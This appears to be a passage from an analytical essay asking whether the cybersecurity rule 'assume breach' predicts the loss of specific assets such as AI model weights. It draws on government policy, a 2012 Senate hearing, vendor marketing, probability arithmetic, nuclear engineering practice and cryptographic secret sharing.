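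The discovery phase is largely an inventory of users, devices, applications and data, because organizations can't restrict access to assets they don't know they have. Later activities include dividing networks into small segments and monitoring who opens which files. Some set up data loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive data on its way out and can block it. This is a modern form of what Carr described in 2012, and it gives defenders a chance to stop a theft after the intruder has found the asset.

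The NSA still lists "assume breach" as a guiding principle. The summary of the 2021 guidance describes a breach as inevitable and the summary of the 2026 primer does not, but this difference is too small to prove a change of view. The guidelines are voluntary, and the NSA tells organisations to adapt them to their own needs, so the figure of 91 activities does not measure how well any network is protected.

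### Where the order stands now

Biden's Executive Order 14028 remains in place, though some of the policy around it has been dropped or left unresolved. Axios' *Trump quietly throws out Biden's cyber policies* (2025) lists zero trust implementation among the programmes that the new administration had rescinded or left unresolved by June 2025. The legal change was narrower. President Trump's order in the Federal Register (2025) amends a separate cybersecurity order that Biden had signed that January, and Trump also changed an older one from the Obama administration. He did not revoke Executive Order 14028, and the NSA was still citing it as the mandate for its work in January 2026.

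The NSA also cited a 2022 memorandum that applied the order's requirements to national security systems, which include classified and military networks. Trump rescinded that memorandum on 12 June 2026, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* (2026). Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), sets requirements at least equal to those for other federal systems in Trump's 2025 order. The director of the NSA continues to manage the security of these systems for the whole government, according to Edwards's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). These changes affect who must do what, but they give no reason to think the government has become more or less confident about keeping intruders away from particular assets.

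Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice in less dramatic language. Its 2021 zero trust design principles tell organisations to treat the network as hostile, even if they own it, and to check each request against an access policy. An engineer can follow this advice without taking a view on whether a breach is inevitable, which suggests that the design does not depend on the word "breach".

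### What the word "inevitable" applies to

Both the NSA's 2021 guidance and Biden's order describe "a breach" as "inevitable". Even if "breach" were used as in NIST's glossary, where it involves lost or exposed data, the claim would be only that an organisation will have some data lost or exposed at some point. An agency with millions of files can be nearly certain of that without knowing whether it will happen to any particular file.

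None of the NIST, NSA, White House or OMB texts describes the loss of a specific asset as inevitable or gives a probability for it. McConnell's remark about intruders taking information at will came closest, but he had left government by then and was describing existing networks.

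## How the rule came to be read as a forecast

The government's written guidance stops short of predicting that attackers will get a particular asset. That prediction came more from how experts talked about the rule, and from how reporters, textbook writers and security companies repeated what they said. The clearest example is a Senate hearing in March 2012, where a senator drew the pessimistic conclusion and a witness answered him.

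### What the witnesses told Senator Portman

Four officials testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee on 20 March about cybersecurity research in the next defence budget. Kaigham Gabriel, acting head of DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, said that attackers could penetrate the department's networks and that billions of dollars had bought a "limited increase in protection". James Peery ran a computer security centre at Sandia National Laboratories, which helps to design American nuclear weapons. He said it was virtually impossible to make an absolutely secure system, but that investment could "dramatically change the cost equation" for adversaries.

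Rob Portman, the subcommittee's senior Republican, told Peery, "But you didn't say that we can stop them," and asked whether an adversary with enough money could get round any defence. It was a good question, because making an attack more expensive doesn't stop an attacker who can afford it.

Portman got a long answer and a short one. The official transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Cybersecurity Research and Development* (2012), attributes both to Peery, but the long one almost certainly came from Zachary Lemnios, the Pentagon's head of research. After that answer, Portman referred to what "Secretary Lemnios is saying" and promised to let Peery speak for himself in a moment. *They're Here*, Breaking Defense's news report of the hearing, also credits the long answer to Lemnios.

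Lemnios compared network defence to electronic warfare, in which each side keeps countering the other's latest measure. Defenders had begun with firewalls and then added programs that watch traffic inside the network. Systems that alter themselves to head off an attack would come next, and adversaries would work on countering those too. On this view defenders never win for good, but they may not need to, because they can keep a secret safe by staying ahead for as long as the secret matters.

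Peery himself answered that people had "the wrong mental model", since nobody expects to keep every spy out of the country. Researchers should assume that the adversary is in the networks and on the machines, he said, and "We've got to protect the data anyway." He added that if attackers couldn't come through an internet gateway, they would come through the supply chain, for example by tampering with equipment before the customer installs it.

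Peery conceded that some attackers will get in, but not that they will get the data. He didn't promise that anyone could protect it either. His laboratory is responsible for assuring that nobody can use an American nuclear weapon without the President's intent, so it can't give up defending its systems once an intruder is on the network.

In his written statement, Peery (2012, *Emerging Threats in Cybersecurity R&D*) lists attempts to secure the perimeter among the things that "are not effective", but he also warns that encrypting everything won't provide adequate security "if you cannot also keep an enemy out of your networks". The two passages are compatible if he meant that a perimeter isn't enough on its own. He wanted to combine measures that each make attacks harder. For example, he suggested making an organisation's machines differ from one another, so that an attacker would have to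 find several flaws at once instead of using the same one everywhere.

Gabriel took a similar view of routine defences such as installing security updates. He compared them to treading water in the middle of the ocean, which is necessary but will end badly without another plan. No witness in the open session recommended that the government stop trying to keep intruders out.

### What the press made of it

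The headline of Threatpost's *Experts Tell Senate* ended "Resistance Is Futile". According to the article, the experts thought perimeter defences "outdated and futile" and wanted the government to stop assuming it could keep outsiders off its networks. This fairly describes Peery's opinion about keeping everybody out, but a reader could easily take it as advice to give up trying. None of the witnesses used the word "futile" in the open session.

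The Threatpost article also changes the order of events. In the hearing, Gabriel made the treading-water comparison when Portman asked why attacks were rising along with spending. Much later, Portman worried about not stopping attackers, and Peery replied with the call to protect the data. The article quotes Peery near the top and puts Gabriel's comparison after Portman's later remark, as if Gabriel were replying to it. As a result, Portman's worry seems to go unanswered, except by a paraphrase in which treading water "inevitably leads to drowning".

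The story became simpler as it spread. CircleID's *US Government Networks Thoroughly Penetrated by Foreign Spies, Experts Tell Senate* contains little more than the claim that perimeter defences are futile and the quotation from Peery. By 22 March the story had reached the technology forum Slashdot, where AZA43 (2012) wrote in *DoD Networks Completely Compromised, Experts Say* that the experts wanted the Defense Department to "simply accept" that its networks were compromised and would probably stay that way.

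Even in this version, the experts were looking for a way to protect data on infected machines. The coverage exaggerated how far they had given up on keeping intruders out, but it didn't report that they had given up on protecting the data. A commenter who claimed to have run an Air Force base's classified network doubted that the witnesses meant anything beyond the unclassified one, which connects to the internet. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but the witnesses hadn't said in open session which networks they meant, and that matters a great deal in judging whether a particular secret is safe.

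Breaking Defense was more careful. It called keeping hackers out altogether "a losing game" and described the alternative as a series of barriers, first to getting access, then to operating inside the network, and finally to retrieving information.

### "Not if, but when" and "they're getting in"

Earlier the same month Robert Mueller, then director of the FBI, had told a security conference that hackers would eventually break into every company they hadn't already broken into. Like the similar saying that Microsoft repeated two years later, this forecast has no deadline and doesn't cover what the hackers take.

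Mueller was trying to persuade companies to report attacks to the FBI. He also said that the country was losing data and ideas and had to find a way "to stop the bleeding", so he evidently thought the losses could be controlled. Wohlsen (2012), in *FBI director*, observed that rising interest in cyber-defence could mean good business for many in the audience.

"Not if, but when" can also refer to an attack, which may not even lead to a breach. Lyle's *'Not If, But When'* reports that Curt Dukes, a senior NSA official, used the phrase this way in a talk after the 2015 intrusions at the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency. Dukes then recommended dividing up the network to limit the adversary's ability to achieve its mission.

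The same talk contains a much better argument for pessimism than the slogan. Dukes said that defenders take hours or days to respond to an intrusion, and by then the adversary has already met its objective. If that is usually true, an organisation that relies on detection alone will usually lose the asset once someone gets in. But he was talking about intruders who had exploited "poorly secured, poorly patched systems". He thought the government would have been much better prepared if it had spent a tenth of the clean-up cost on good security at the start.

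Michael Hayden's remark that "if somebody wants to get in, they're getting in" has stayed in circulation longer than any of these, usually without its ending. The O'Reilly textbook that treats it as the core of the approach ends the quotation at "Accept that." In the original interview, CBS News' *FBI fighting two-front war on growing enemy*, Hayden went on to say he told clients they were in the fight whether they knew it or not. He told them they were "almost certainly" penetrated but should "take heart", because other lines of defence could minimise the damage.

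Hayden therefore believed the breach was a fact, not just a design assumption. He didn't think everything was lost, but minimising damage isn't the same as keeping the most valuable secret, and he gave no figures for how often clients managed that. He also had a business interest, as he was working for the Chertoff Group, which advised companies that foreign states had targeted. He called cyber security the biggest growth area "bar none".

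John Walton of Microsoft came closest to what the press had attributed to the Senate witnesses. In the talk that iTnews covered, he said, "We're assuming breach, so we're not trying to prevent it." He was explaining exercises meant to speed up detection and recovery, and Microsoft kept paying for prevention, so the remark shouldn't be taken literally. Microsoft put the point better in a post on its cloud blog, where it dated the strategy to 2009. It wrote that breaches "can and will occur", so a company shouldn't focus "solely" on preventing them.

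### How vendors turn "assume" into "inevitable"

Some companies that sell security products change the meaning of the rule within a few sentences. Plurilock's *What is "Assume Breach?"* begins with a planning assumption, "the premise that attackers have already penetrated an organization's defenses". It then forecasts that determined adversaries with enough resources "will eventually find ways through". By the end of the definition, organisations that follow the rule are "assuming compromise is inevitable or already underway". A reader who accepts this definition as design advice also accepts a prediction. The page also offers simulated attacks and a monitoring service, with a link labelled "Implement Assume Breach Now".

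Active Countermeasures' *Threat Hunting and the Philosophy of Assumed Breach* credits Microsoft with the advice to operate "as if adversaries are already present". But the article drops the "as if" when it tells defenders, in its own words, to ask what to do "when prevention inevitably fails", and then where the adversaries are "currently operating in our environment". It ends with an advertisement for AC-Hunter, a tool for threat hunting. Threat hunting means searching a network for intruders that automatic alarms have missed, so customers who are sure they have intruders have an obvious reason to buy such a tool.

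These companies may still be right about intruders, but only part of the forecast serves their commercial interest. A company that sells detection gains when customers think a breach is certain, but loses if they think theft is certain too, because detection would then be pointless. So both vendors say that a fast response can limit the harm, and Plurilock says it can "prevent catastrophic damage". Their marketing is a reason to discount claims that everybody has been breached, but it isn't the source of the belief that theft is unavoidable.

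Victims have more to gain from that belief, because a company that has lost something valuable would rather people thought no defence could have prevented the loss. Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, told the 2012 hearing that Google and others in the headlines were first inclined to blame a foreign state, implying that nobody could hold them accountable for failing to stop one.

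### The best case for the forecast

People who read "assume breach" as a forecast have a good argument, even allowing for slogans and sales talk. Organisations adopted an expensive and often irritating way of running their networks because intruders kept getting into places that had tried hard to keep them out. The NSA called a breach "inevitable", and Hayden told paying clients that they had almost certainly suffered one. Planning for a breach isn't the same as predicting one, but many security specialists also said that breaches would happen.

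The number of possible targets is also a reason to expect a breach. Active Countermeasures argues that when an organisation has thousands of machines and tens of thousands of accounts to protect, the probability of a successful compromise "approaches certainty over time". Suppose a hypothetical company has 10,000 accounts, and an attacker has a 1 in 100,000 chance each month of taking over any given one. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one takeover is about 10 per cent in the first month, 70 per cent within a year and more than 99 per cent within five years. Real attacks aren't independent, since one software flaw can expose many accounts together, but a large organisation that many people attack should still expect a breach eventually.

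The argument supports only a forecast that someone will get in somewhere, over a long enough time. If only one of the 10,000 accounts can open the company's signing key, then on the same numbers the chance that the attacker takes over that account directly within five years is about 0.06 per cent. The true risk to the key is higher, because an intruder can start from another account and work towards it. The number of accounts is not enough to calculate how much higher, because that depends on what lies between the intruder and the key and on how fast the defenders react.

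An engineer can assume the worst about a breach and still design in the expectation that the asset will survive it. In the Azure Security Podcast's *Practical Zero Trust* (2022), a host who works on Microsoft's databases describes reviewing a large South American bank's plans for online banking. The bank intended to encrypt customers' passwords and keep the decryption key elsewhere on its systems. The host told the bank that an attack was "guaranteed" and asked the staff to imagine an attacker with access to everything. Such an attacker would find the key and could read every password.

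However, the bank only needed to check that customers knew their passwords, so it switched to storing a salted, iterated hash of each one. The hash is made by mixing the password with a random value and scrambling it many times in a way that nobody can directly reverse. When a customer logs in, the bank does the same to what the customer typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the whole database can still guess weak passwords and test them against the hashes, and an intruder who stays in the system might capture passwords as customers type them. The host therefore slightly overstates the protection in saying that an attacker who copies the database gets nothing usable. But the engineers found this change by assuming the worst about the breach, and it made the stolen file far less valuable.

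### The argument applied to AI weights

None of these officials and vendors was talking about AI model weights, so the strongest argument from their general claims that weights will be stolen is a reconstruction, not a view any of them stated.

The argument for reading the rule as a forecast starts with a large AI developer that has thousands of accounts and many suppliers, and a foreign intelligence service that can keep trying for years. A breach somewhere is then close to certain. The service wants the model weights in particular, so it won't settle for whatever it finds first. If it fails through the network, it can tamper with a supplier's product or recruit an employee, and each failure may teach it something about the defences.

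The developer has to load the weights onto the machines that answer customers' requests, and its researchers need to work with them, so it can't lock them away. It can't use the bank's solution either, because the model can't run on irreversibly scrambled weights. The service needs to succeed only once, because the developer can't recall a stolen copy. A software company, by contrast, can replace a stolen signing key and tell customers to reject the old one. If the service has even a modest chance on each attempt and can make enough attempts, it will probably succeed.

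This is a serious argument, and Portman's question strengthens it, because a state that values the weights highly enough may put up with almost any difficulty the defences create. But the argument holds only if attempts continue while the weights are still worth stealing and each new attempt has a real chance of success, even though a failed one can alert the developer and lead it to close the route. Only the near-certainty of a breach somewhere comes from the thinking behind "assume breach". The rest depends on what the attacker wants, how the developer handles the weights and how well the defences work, which people could debate without knowing the rule.

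## Whether the forecast follows from the rule

A person can be certain that a breach will happen and still think an attacker is unlikely to get a particular asset. These beliefs are about different probabilities, and "assume breach" doesn't specify either one.

### Splitting the risk in two

If an attacker can get the asset only by first breaching the system, then

P(L) = P(B) × P(L|B)

Here P(L) is the probability of losing the asset within some period, such as two years, P(B) is the probability of at least one breach in that period, and P(L|B) is the probability of losing the asset given at least one breach. Suppose a software company has a 60 per cent chance of a breach, and a breach has a 10 per cent chance of leading to the theft of its signing key. The chance of losing the key is then 6 per cent.

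Engineers who assume breach set P(B) to 1 during design, so they work on P(L|B), the only number left to improve. The assumption doesn't change the true P(B), because writing "assume breach" on a plan doesn't make the company's laptops easier to infect. The true P(L|B) depends on how well the engineers do their job.

Many security specialists do believe that breaches are close to certain, and someone who expects the key to be stolen could rely on that belief instead of the rule. In the example, raising P(B) from 60 to 100 per cent raises the chance of losing the key from 6 to 10 per cent. It can't go any higher unless P(L|B) changes. Concluding that the attacker will probably get the key requires separate evidence that P(L|B) is above 50 per cent.

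The length of the period matters, because an attacker with a small chance on each attempt can have a large chance over many. If each intrusion has a 3 per cent chance of reaching the key, the chance that at least one of 20 independent intrusions reaches it is 46 per cent. P(L|B) has to cover everything that follows the first breach, including later breaches, so a figure taken from one intrusion will be too low for a persistent attacker. But the 46 per cent figure will be too high if defenders learn from failed attempts and make later ones less likely to succeed.

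An attacker can get the asset without breaching the network, for example by picking up an unencrypted backup disc that an employee left on a train. The formula then needs another term for these losses, and restricting movement inside the network does not reduce that term.

### Paying for containment when a breach is unlikely

Planning for a breach can be sensible even when a breach is improbable. Suppose an asset is worth $1bn and an intruder who gets in has a 0.8 chance of taking it. The owner can cut this chance to 0.2 by spending $10m on barriers inside the network. If a breach happens, the barriers save an average of 0.6 × $1bn, or $600m. They are worth buying if the probability of a breach is above about 1.7 per cent ($10m ÷ $600m).

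At a 5 per cent chance of a breach, the barriers reduce the expected loss from $40m to $10m, so the owner spends $10m to save $30m. At 1 per cent the barriers save only $6m, so the owner shouldn't buy them. An owner who couldn't survive the loss would have reason to pay at even lower probabilities. So if a company buys the barriers after a calculation like this, we learn only that it puts P(B) above 1.7 per cent, which could mean 2 per cent or 99 per cent.

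We also can't infer from the purchase that the company expects to keep the asset. If the barriers cut the probability of losing it after a breach only from 0.99 to 0.95, they would still save $40m per breach on average, and would be worth buying if P(B) were above 25 per cent. A company may therefore reasonably pay for protection that will probably fail. We can infer only that the company thinks something done inside the network can affect the result.

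### Accepting a premise without believing it

Engineers who assume breach are doing what philosophers call acceptance. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, distinguishes believing a claim from accepting it, which means taking it for granted in a particular piece of practical reasoning. Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, quotes Bratman's example of a person planning a building project who has only a range of possible prices from each contractor. To avoid running out of money, the planner assumes that every contractor will charge the top of the range. The same person would reason differently when betting on the final bill, if the closest guess won. With ten contractors who each quote $20,000 to $30,000, for instance, the planner might budget $300,000 but bet on $250,000.

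The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described acceptance as a policy of using a claim as a premise. In *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, Soter explains that people can choose to accept a claim for practical or moral reasons, but on the standard view they can't simply choose to believe something against the evidence. A lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent while believing the client is guilty, and stop accepting it when talking with friends. Similarly, a security engineer can assume in a design meeting that the company has an intruder, then tell an insurer that it probably doesn't.

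An accepted premise can be optimistic too. Bratman describes a soldier who doubts he will live through the day but plans his tour of the battlefield as if he will, because he couldn't plan the day otherwise. His plan is not evidence that he will survive.

Paglieri thinks that beliefs and goals explain these cases without a separate attitude of acceptance. The builder believes that top prices are unlikely but possible, wants to avoid financial trouble, and so plans for those prices. On this account too, planning for a bad event requires only the belief that it might happen, much as a 1.7 per cent chance of a breach is enough for the owner of the $1bn asset. The argument about "assume breach" therefore doesn't depend on which philosopher is right.

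People can also believe what they accept, as Michael Hayden evidently did about breaches. An engineer who assumes a breach need not believe in one, but the distinction between acceptance and belief can't show what a particular expert thinks. It would help to ask the expert for odds, as in the builder's bet, with separate odds for the breach and the theft.

### What a company's adoption of the rule reveals

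Adoption of the rule could still be evidence that attackers will succeed, since companies may adopt it because they know something about how attacks usually end. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more common adoption is among companies that will lose their asset than among companies that won't.

Suppose, again for illustration, that 300 of 1,000 companies will lose their most valuable file in the next few years, and that 95 per cent of those 300 and 90 per cent of the other 700 have adopted the rule. That makes 285 adopters that will lose the file and 630 that will not, so about 31 per cent of the 915 adopters will lose it. Learning that a company assumes breach should therefore raise an estimate of 30 per cent to about 31 per cent.

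Adoption would be much better evidence that a company will lose its files if companies that were going to keep theirs rarely adopted the rule. If only 30 per cent of them had adopted it, the estimate would rise to 58 per cent. This may have been closer to the truth around 2010, when Google began rebuilding its network after a theft. But a US president has since ordered civilian agencies in general to plan for zero trust, and Microsoft recommends "assume breach" to customers of every kind. Organisations with very different risks now follow the same advice, so adoption is weak evidence of the risk any one of them faces.

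If the rule works, learning that a company has adopted it should slightly lower the estimated chance that the company loses the file. Suppose containment prevents some thefts, so that adopters make up 85 per cent of the companies that lose the file and 90 per cent of those that don't. Learning that a company has adopted the rule then lowers the estimate from 30 per cent to 29.

An intelligence agency may know far more than the public about how intrusions end, but we can't learn that from its recommendation of the rule. It would have reason to recommend the rule if it had seen intruders steal the data from many poorly divided networks, and also if it had seen internal barriers stop many intruders. We would need its case files to know which it had seen.

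### Assumptions of failure in other fields

Cryptographers have long followed Kerckhoffs's principle, which Garratt (2018), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Realistic, Strong and Provable Key Exchange Security*, describes as the assumption that the adversary knows how a system works. The designer relies only on the secrecy of the key. Garratt illustrates the danger of relying on more than that with Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. Hans-Thilo Schmidt, a German, sold Enigma secrets to the French in the 1930s. A designer who had assumed that the enemy had a machine would have been right, because in 1941 the crew of HMS Bulldog captured one intact from a submarine.

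The Allies read many Enigma messages, but this supports the forecast less than it might seem to, because owning a machine wasn't enough. Some versions had more than 158 quintillion possible settings, so codebreakers had to exploit weaknesses in the cipher and in how operators used it, or capture the codebooks that listed the settings. Today designers publish protocols such as TLS, which protects online banking. Attackers therefore know how TLS works, but this alone doesn't let them read customers' bank statements.

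Nuclear engineers make a similar assumption about equipment. Basic and Vrbanic (2015), in *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion*, a report for the Canadian nuclear regulator, explain that a safety system must be able to do its job despite any single failure. If cooling a reactor takes one pump, for example, the designer can install two and check that either is enough. The designer assumes that each pump in turn has failed, without predicting that either will. The analysis must also allow for identifiable faults that nobody can detect, which is close to assuming an unnoticed intruder.

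The nuclear industry has separate words for assumptions and forecasts. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) calls rules "deterministic" if they assess safety without considering an event's probability, and "risk-informed" if they consider both probability and consequences. An engineer can assume in one calculation that a pump has failed and estimate in another how often pumps fail. Security engineers have no equally familiar pair of terms, which probably makes it easier to mistake their design assumptions for estimates.

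Even so, engineers give some weight to probability when choosing which failures to assume. Basic and Vrbanic quote an international standard that lets designers leave out the failure of a passive component, one with no moving parts such as a pipe, if they can justify great confidence that the failure is very unlikely. When a failure is included, that is therefore weak evidence that somebody thought it worth worrying about. Basic and Vrbanic also warn that excessively cautious assumptions can lead to constraints that make components less reliable.

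Nuclear sites plan for human attackers as well. A design-basis threat describes the attackers that a site's security must be able to defeat, including their number, their weapons and whether an insider helps them. It is an example of the broader engineering practice of setting design bases. Pietrangelo, in *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases*, quotes the US definition of a plant's design bases, which include values chosen as "reference bounds for design".

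People who prepare a site for a certain number of armed attackers aren't predicting that the attackers will come, and their defenses may not stop a larger group. "Assume breach" is vaguer because it sets no limit on what the intruder controls, which might be one salesperson's laptop or the account of an administrator who can open everything. Until an engineer specifies that limit, nobody can check whether the design would protect the asset.

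### When one failure opens every barrier

Defenders can easily underestimate P(L|B) by multiplying together the chances of an intruder getting past each barrier. Suppose five barriers stand between an intruder and a signing key, and the intruder gets past each of them half the time. If the barriers are independent, the chance of getting past all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent.

Now suppose there is also a 30 per cent chance of one shared failure that opens all five barriers, such as the intruder taking over an administrator's account that controls them. The chance of losing the key becomes 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.03, or about 32 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but the error is realistic, and ignoring the shared failure here makes the risk look about ten times smaller than it is.

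Five more barriers of the same kind would reduce the risk only from 32 to 30 per cent. Reducing the chance of the shared failure from 30 to 5 per cent would reduce the overall risk to 8 per cent. Microsoft's tier 0, which isolates the servers that check everybody's logins, guards against this kind of failure.

Nuclear regulators have had the same problem with backup equipment. Basic and Vrbanic note that a fire, a flood or a human action can disable several components at once. Under the US definition, reprinted on the website CustomsMobile, multiple failures from a single occurrence count as one failure. A designer therefore can't claim a second pump as protection if the same flood would stop both pumps.

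In 2005 advisers to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, acknowledged that the criterion had not always made systems reliable enough. They said duplicate equipment alone might not cope with failures with a common cause, or with several human errors, and that the NRC had added requirements for diversity. Diversity means using different kinds of equipment, so that one flaw doesn't disable all of it. James Peery's suggestion to the Senate that an organisation's machines should differ from one another follows the same reasoning.

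Shared failures are probably a bigger problem in computer security than in a power station, because an intruder deliberately looks for the account that gives access to everything, while a flood reaches the room that contains both pumps only by chance. An estimate based on how often systems fail by accident would not account for this deliberate search.

A compromised security tool can expose every system it monitors. In *Cybersecurity Challenges and Opportunities*, a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories, Talbot (2011) argues that each monitoring program or analyst added to a communication path increases the probability of compromise, because a system that can detect everything inside it can also reveal all of it. Talbot offers this as a thought experiment, without measurements. Removing the monitors would give an intruder more time to work unseen. But a tool that can read every machine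 in a company is an obvious target, so an engineer who assumes breach has to consider what happens if an intruder controls it.

Shared failures are a good reason to doubt that P(L|B) is tiny just because a system has many layers. They don't show that P(L|B) is high in a particular system, since the 30 per cent in the example could have been 1 per cent or 90. To estimate it, somebody would have to find out what that system's barriers have in common.

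### A secret that survives a breach

Cryptographers have proved that an attacker can control part of a system and still learn nothing about the secret it holds. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) wanted to store a cryptographic key safely. A breakdown can destroy a key kept on only one computer, but keeping copies on several computers gives a thief more places to steal it from. Shamir divided the secret into pieces so that a chosen number of them, k, are enough to rebuild it, while k − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it.

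When two pieces are needed, the method works because it takes two points to determine a straight line. The secret is the height of the line at x = 0, and each server stores the height at a different x. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11, so 13 becomes 2.

Suppose the secret is 7. A computer picks a random multiplier from 0 to 10, say 3, which gives the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. Server 1 stores f(1) = 10. The computer subtracts 11 from any value above 10, so server 2 stores 2 instead of f(2) = 13, and server 3 stores 5 instead of f(3) = 16. The computer then erases the 7 and the 3.

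An intruder breaks into server 1 and reads the point (1, 10). For every possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one line fits both that secret and the point.

| Possible secret | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier that fits (1, 10) | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Value on server 2 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

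Because the computer chose the multiplier at random, the stolen point doesn't make any of these secrets more likely than another. If the intruder had no other information, the chance of guessing the secret is 1 in 11 both before and after the breach. A faster computer wouldn't improve those odds. A real system would use a number far larger than 11, which makes a lucky guess practically impossible.

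The first stolen piece tells the intruder nothing about the secret. If the intruder also breaks into server 2 and reads (2, 2), only one column of the table fits, and the secret is 7. The intruder can also calculate this directly. The height changes by 2 − 10 = −8 between the two points, which is 3 modulo 11, so the height at x = 0 is 10 − 3 = 7.

An engineer can therefore take it as certain that an attacker controls any one of the three servers, and still prove that the secret is safe. This shows that the loss of a secret doesn't follow logically from a breach. Most real systems may not be built this way, though, and an attacker who can break into one server may be able to break into another.

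The proof also applies only while the pieces are apart. Shamir describes a company that signs its cheques electronically and wants three executives to approve each one. Each executive has a card with one piece, and a signing device combines the pieces from any three cards into a copy of the key, which it later destroys. A dishonest executive would need two accomplices, but an intruder who controlled the device while it was signing could copy the key. Later cryptographers found ways for several machines to sign jointly without putting the key together, though a short key is much easier to protect in use than a huge set of model weights.

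### Replacing the pieces before a thief has enough

When a secret is split among several servers, a patient attacker might break into server 1 this year and server 2 next year. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) describes a defence in which the servers regularly replace their pieces with new ones that encode the same secret, then erase the old ones.

In the example, the servers could add the line 5x to the original. This line has height 0 at x = 0, so the secret remains 7, but the sum is a new line, 7 + 8x, and the pieces change from 10, 2 and 5 to 4, 1 and 9. No server has to know the secret. Each one picks a random line with height 0 at x = 0, keeps one point on it, and privately sends each other server a different point. Each server then adds the points it receives, and the one it kept, to its old piece.

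Suppose the thief has the old piece from server 1, which is 10, and later steals the new piece from server 2, which is 1. The two pieces come from different lines, so together they still leave all eleven secrets equally likely. Treating them as points on one line gives the secret as 8, which is wrong. To recover the secret, the thief needs two pieces from the same period.

Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that has to last five years. If the servers replace their pieces every week, the attacker has one week, instead of five years, to break into enough of them. Alon, Galil and Yung (1995), in *Efficient Dynamic-Resharing "Verifiable Secret Sharing" Against Mobile Adversary*, consider the same kind of attacker, who may control every server at some time but only a limited number in any one period.

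This can make loss unlikely even when a breach is almost certain. Suppose each of the three servers has a 1 per cent chance of an intrusion in any week, independently of the others, and staff remove every intruder by the end of the week. Over five years, the chance of at least one breach is more than 99.9 per cent. The attacker's chance of collecting two pieces is 98 per cent if the pieces never change, but about 7 per cent if they are replaced every week.

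In this example, a breach is almost inevitable, but the attacker still probably fails. However, if all three servers run the same flawed software and an intruder who can enter one can enter all of them in the same week, the chance of losing the secret is 93 per cent, and replacing the pieces makes no difference.

Herzberg and colleagues assume in their proof that the attacker controls fewer than half the servers in any period and can't break the encryption and signatures that protect the servers' messages. If an intruder is on a server while the pieces are changing, that server counts as compromised both before and after the change. They also assume that the staff can remove a detected intruder, for example by restarting the server with clean software.

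In the three-server example, an unnoticed intruder who stays on server 1 doesn't defeat the scheme at once. But the proof allows only one compromised server per week, so an intrusion on another server, in any week, reveals the secret.

### Getting security back after a compromise

Secret sharing keeps an attacker from getting enough pieces to recover the secret. Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and Garratt, in *On post-compromise security* (2016), consider a worse case, in which the attacker has already compromised the secrets of one of the people communicating. They prove that some security is still possible under certain conditions, though they acknowledge that it may seem impossible.

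Suppose Alice and Bob exchange private messages, and an attacker copies the long-term key Bob uses to prove who he is. If every conversation starts afresh from the long-term keys, the attacker can make the same calculations as Bob and keep impersonating him. Garratt proves that no protocol of this kind can recover.

Alice and Bob can solve this by keeping a secret that each conversation updates, and making the next conversation's encryption key depend on it. If they complete one exchange that the attacker doesn't compromise, they share a value that the attacker lacks, and Bob's stolen key is no longer enough to impersonate him. If the attacker compromises every exchange, Alice and Bob never get such a value, and the proof doesn't guarantee them any protection.

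Recovery is easier if the attacker could use Bob's key but not copy it. Bob might keep the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs messages without revealing the key. An attacker who controls the device for an hour can impersonate Bob for that hour. In a badly designed protocol, the attacker could also have the device sign a message, then use that signed message weeks later. Alice can prevent this by sending a new random number at the start of each conversation and requiring Bob to sign it. Bob's signature then proves his identity as long as the attacker has lost access to the device before the conversation begins.

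Signal, the protocol that encrypts WhatsApp messages, uses these ideas. It carries secrets from one session to the next and continually replaces most of its keys. Garratt and his colleagues gave the first proof of its security.

However, the attacker keeps whatever they have already read. *How fast do you heal?*, by Blazy, Boureanu and colleagues, describes post-compromise security as limiting a breach to a certain number of messages, and classifies protocols by how quickly they recover. Limiting a breach this way is valuable for a conversation, where there are always new messages to protect, but does much less for a single file, because a thief who has copied all of it does not need the next version.

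Garratt also warns that a proof covers only the attacks its authors considered. It may not cover software bugs, or attacks that infer a secret from physical signs such as a computer's power use. A proof can show that the conditional loss probability is practically zero against an attacker who uses only the attacks it covers. To estimate how often real attackers would use others, we need evidence from people who have tried to break into working systems.

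## Exercises that start with the attacker inside

An assumed-breach exercise gives testers some access to a system and asks them to reach a named target. The results help estimate P(L|B), the chance of losing the asset given a breach, but they provide no evidence about P(B), the chance of a breach, because the company grants the access.

### What the testers do

Suppose the software company wants to know how well it protects its signing key. It gives the testers a salesperson's laptop and password, allows them six weeks, and tells only two managers about the exercise. The rules forbid the testers to interrupt customers' services or threaten staff. The testers can prove they reached the key by copying a harmless file stored beside it, so they don't have to take the key itself. Afterwards the company knows whether they succeeded, how long they took, which barriers slowed them down, and whether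 and when the blue team noticed them.

The company could make the testers find their own way in, which would also test its outer defences. But the testers might spend five of the six weeks getting in and have little time left to test the inside. If they never got in, the company would learn nothing about P(L|B).

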